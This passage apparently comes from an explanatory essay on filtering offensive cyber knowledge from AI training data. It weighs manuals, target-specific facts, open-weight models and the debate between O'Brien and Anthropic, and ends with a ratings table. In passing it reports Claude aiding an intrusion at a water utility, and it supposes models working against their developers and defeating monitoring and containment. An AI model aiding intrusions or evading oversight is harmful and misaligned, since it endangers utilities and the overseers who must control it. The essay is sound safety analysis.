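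However, this knowledge is in instructions written for people who have just bought the device. During the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation for the gateway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists online retrieval among the ways a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it.

An attacker would have to supply little text. A 500-page manual with 600 tokens per page comes to about 300,000 tokens, a thousandth of the text that failed to fully retrain O'Brien's models. That text covered a broad field of science, though, while an attacker targeting one make of controller needs only one manual, or a few pages of it. This may partly explain why filtering holds up less well for niche topics than for whole fields. Attackers who don't have the manual can sometimes learn the same facts from the device, as Forescout's researchers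 did with Claude's help, though they destroyed a controller in the process.

A filter could still delay an attacker who doesn't know what to look up. A model trained without text on industrial equipment may fail to identify an unfamiliar device on the network as a pump controller. But devices often report their make and model, and an agent that can search the web needs little more than that to find out what they do.

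Filtering would hurt defenders somewhat, but not much more than attackers. An engineer at a small waterworks who asks a model how to restrict access to a controller needs the same manual pages as an intruder, and is more likely to have them already. The loss would fall mainly on people who don't know which document they need, such as a town's only IT technician the morning after an alarm. They work for the organisations that can least afford a specialist. If the technician's model can read manuals, filtering would do little harm, but it would also give little protection, because the attacker's model can read them too.

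### Target-specific knowledge

Filtering out facts about a specific plant would change almost nothing, because the training text contains so few of them. In the formula, D holds almost no information about T. These facts would otherwise be ideal to filter, since a model could not work them out by reasoning and few ordinary users would miss them.

The public facts would be hard for a classifier to spot. A tender notice that names a waterworks' control system looks like thousands of other tender notices. The danger may also come only from combining innocuous sources, as with Sean Gorman's map. A filter cautious enough to catch such material would also discard planning documents, company news and local journalism. The model would probably not have retained the details this removed, and a search engine would still find them.

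Leaked passwords and stolen configuration files are an exception. They follow recognisable patterns and have no legitimate public use, so a developer loses nothing by removing them and should exclude them for privacy reasons in any case. The security gain is small, because the attackers who hit the Polish manufacturer could have found its firewall configuration on a criminal forum even if no model had memorised it.

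### The case for trying

Kyle O'Brien would still like researchers to test whether a filter can remove offensive cyber knowledge while leaving knowledge of ordinary software engineering intact. He concedes that this may be difficult, but he had expected biology to be difficult too, and a fairly simple filter worked there. He thinks success would be valuable enough to justify trying.

His reason has more to do with models that might work against their own developer than with foreign intruders. Some safety researchers plan for this possibility and want to contain such a model with monitoring and restricted permissions. A model that knows less about breaking into computers should find these harder to defeat. The developer can also confine the model to the company's own machines, with no web search or security documents, so that it cannot easily make up for what the filter removed. Product knowledge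 would then be hard to recover, because the model can't work it out by reasoning. General technique is still a worry, since a model capable enough to need containing may also be capable enough to work it out.

Open-weight models offer another reason to filter. Anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals with a little retraining and switch off any monitoring, so missing knowledge may be the only safeguard that lasts. Someone with the skill and money to collect 300 million tokens of good training text could weaken that safeguard, and so could someone who gives the model the right documents. A person who doesn't know which documents those are would get less help. This might matter quite a lot, because many of the attacks in Poland and elsewhere needed persistence more than brilliance, and a model that supplies the missing competence would let more people attempt them.

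If one company filters its open model, an unskilled attacker can download another, so the filter mostly diverts attackers unless the other good open models are filtered too. Filtering biology data has the same problem, but there are more hackers than would-be makers of biological weapons, and hackers trade tools freely, so word of a better model would spread quickly.

Anthropic has been sceptical of filtering even for biology. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, has explained that the company considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only the most specific information had little effect, and removing more had mixed results. He expected that a filter strong enough to make a model truly unhelpful for weapons work would also remove its knowledge of a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He also expected the problem to get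 worse as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that monitor users' questions and the model's answers. Wei said the balance might differ for other threats, particularly where a subject has little legitimate use.

O'Brien replied that it was hard to learn much from this without details. He wanted to know how careful the filtering was, and whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which in his own work prevented most of the damage to the model's general biology knowledge. He also suggested training a filtered model for most people, then teaching the missing subject to a separate version for registered specialists. GRAM would do something similar without requiring a second model. For cybersecurity, this is probably the most attractive version of the idea, because defenders could keep the knowledge that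 the public version lacks.

The two positions can be reconciled because the value of filtering depends on how a model is released. A company that runs its model on its own servers gains little from filtering, because it can watch for misuse, change its safeguards quickly and keep the knowledge for customers who need it. A developer who publishes the weights can do none of this afterwards. But Wei's worry about losing useful abilities applies more to cybersecurity than to biology, since programming is one of the main uses people pay for, and finding flaws seems to be part of it.

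The ratings below are judgements. They cover two parts of general technique separately, finding flaws and exploiting them, because Opus 5 did much better at the first than at the second.

| Layer | Presence in training text | Recoverable by reasoning or reading | Cost of filtering to defenders | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technique: finding flaws | Abundant, and mixed into ordinary writing about code | Largely by reasoning, for a model that programs well | High, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it | Small |
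| General technique: exploiting flaws | Plentiful, but more often in specialised text | Partly by reasoning; more easily by reading | Moderate, mostly for people who test their own systems | Some delay for unskilled users of open-weight models and for models cut off from search; untested |
| Product knowledge | Sparse, in manuals, protocol descriptions and some code | Hardly by reasoning; easily by reading the manual, sometimes by experiment | Low if the defender's model can read the manual, otherwise moderate | Potentially large for a model that cannot look things up; slight for one that can |
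| Target-specific knowledge | Very little, scattered through public records and leaks | Not by reasoning; by searching the web or observing the target | None for leaked passwords; considerable for public records | Close to none |
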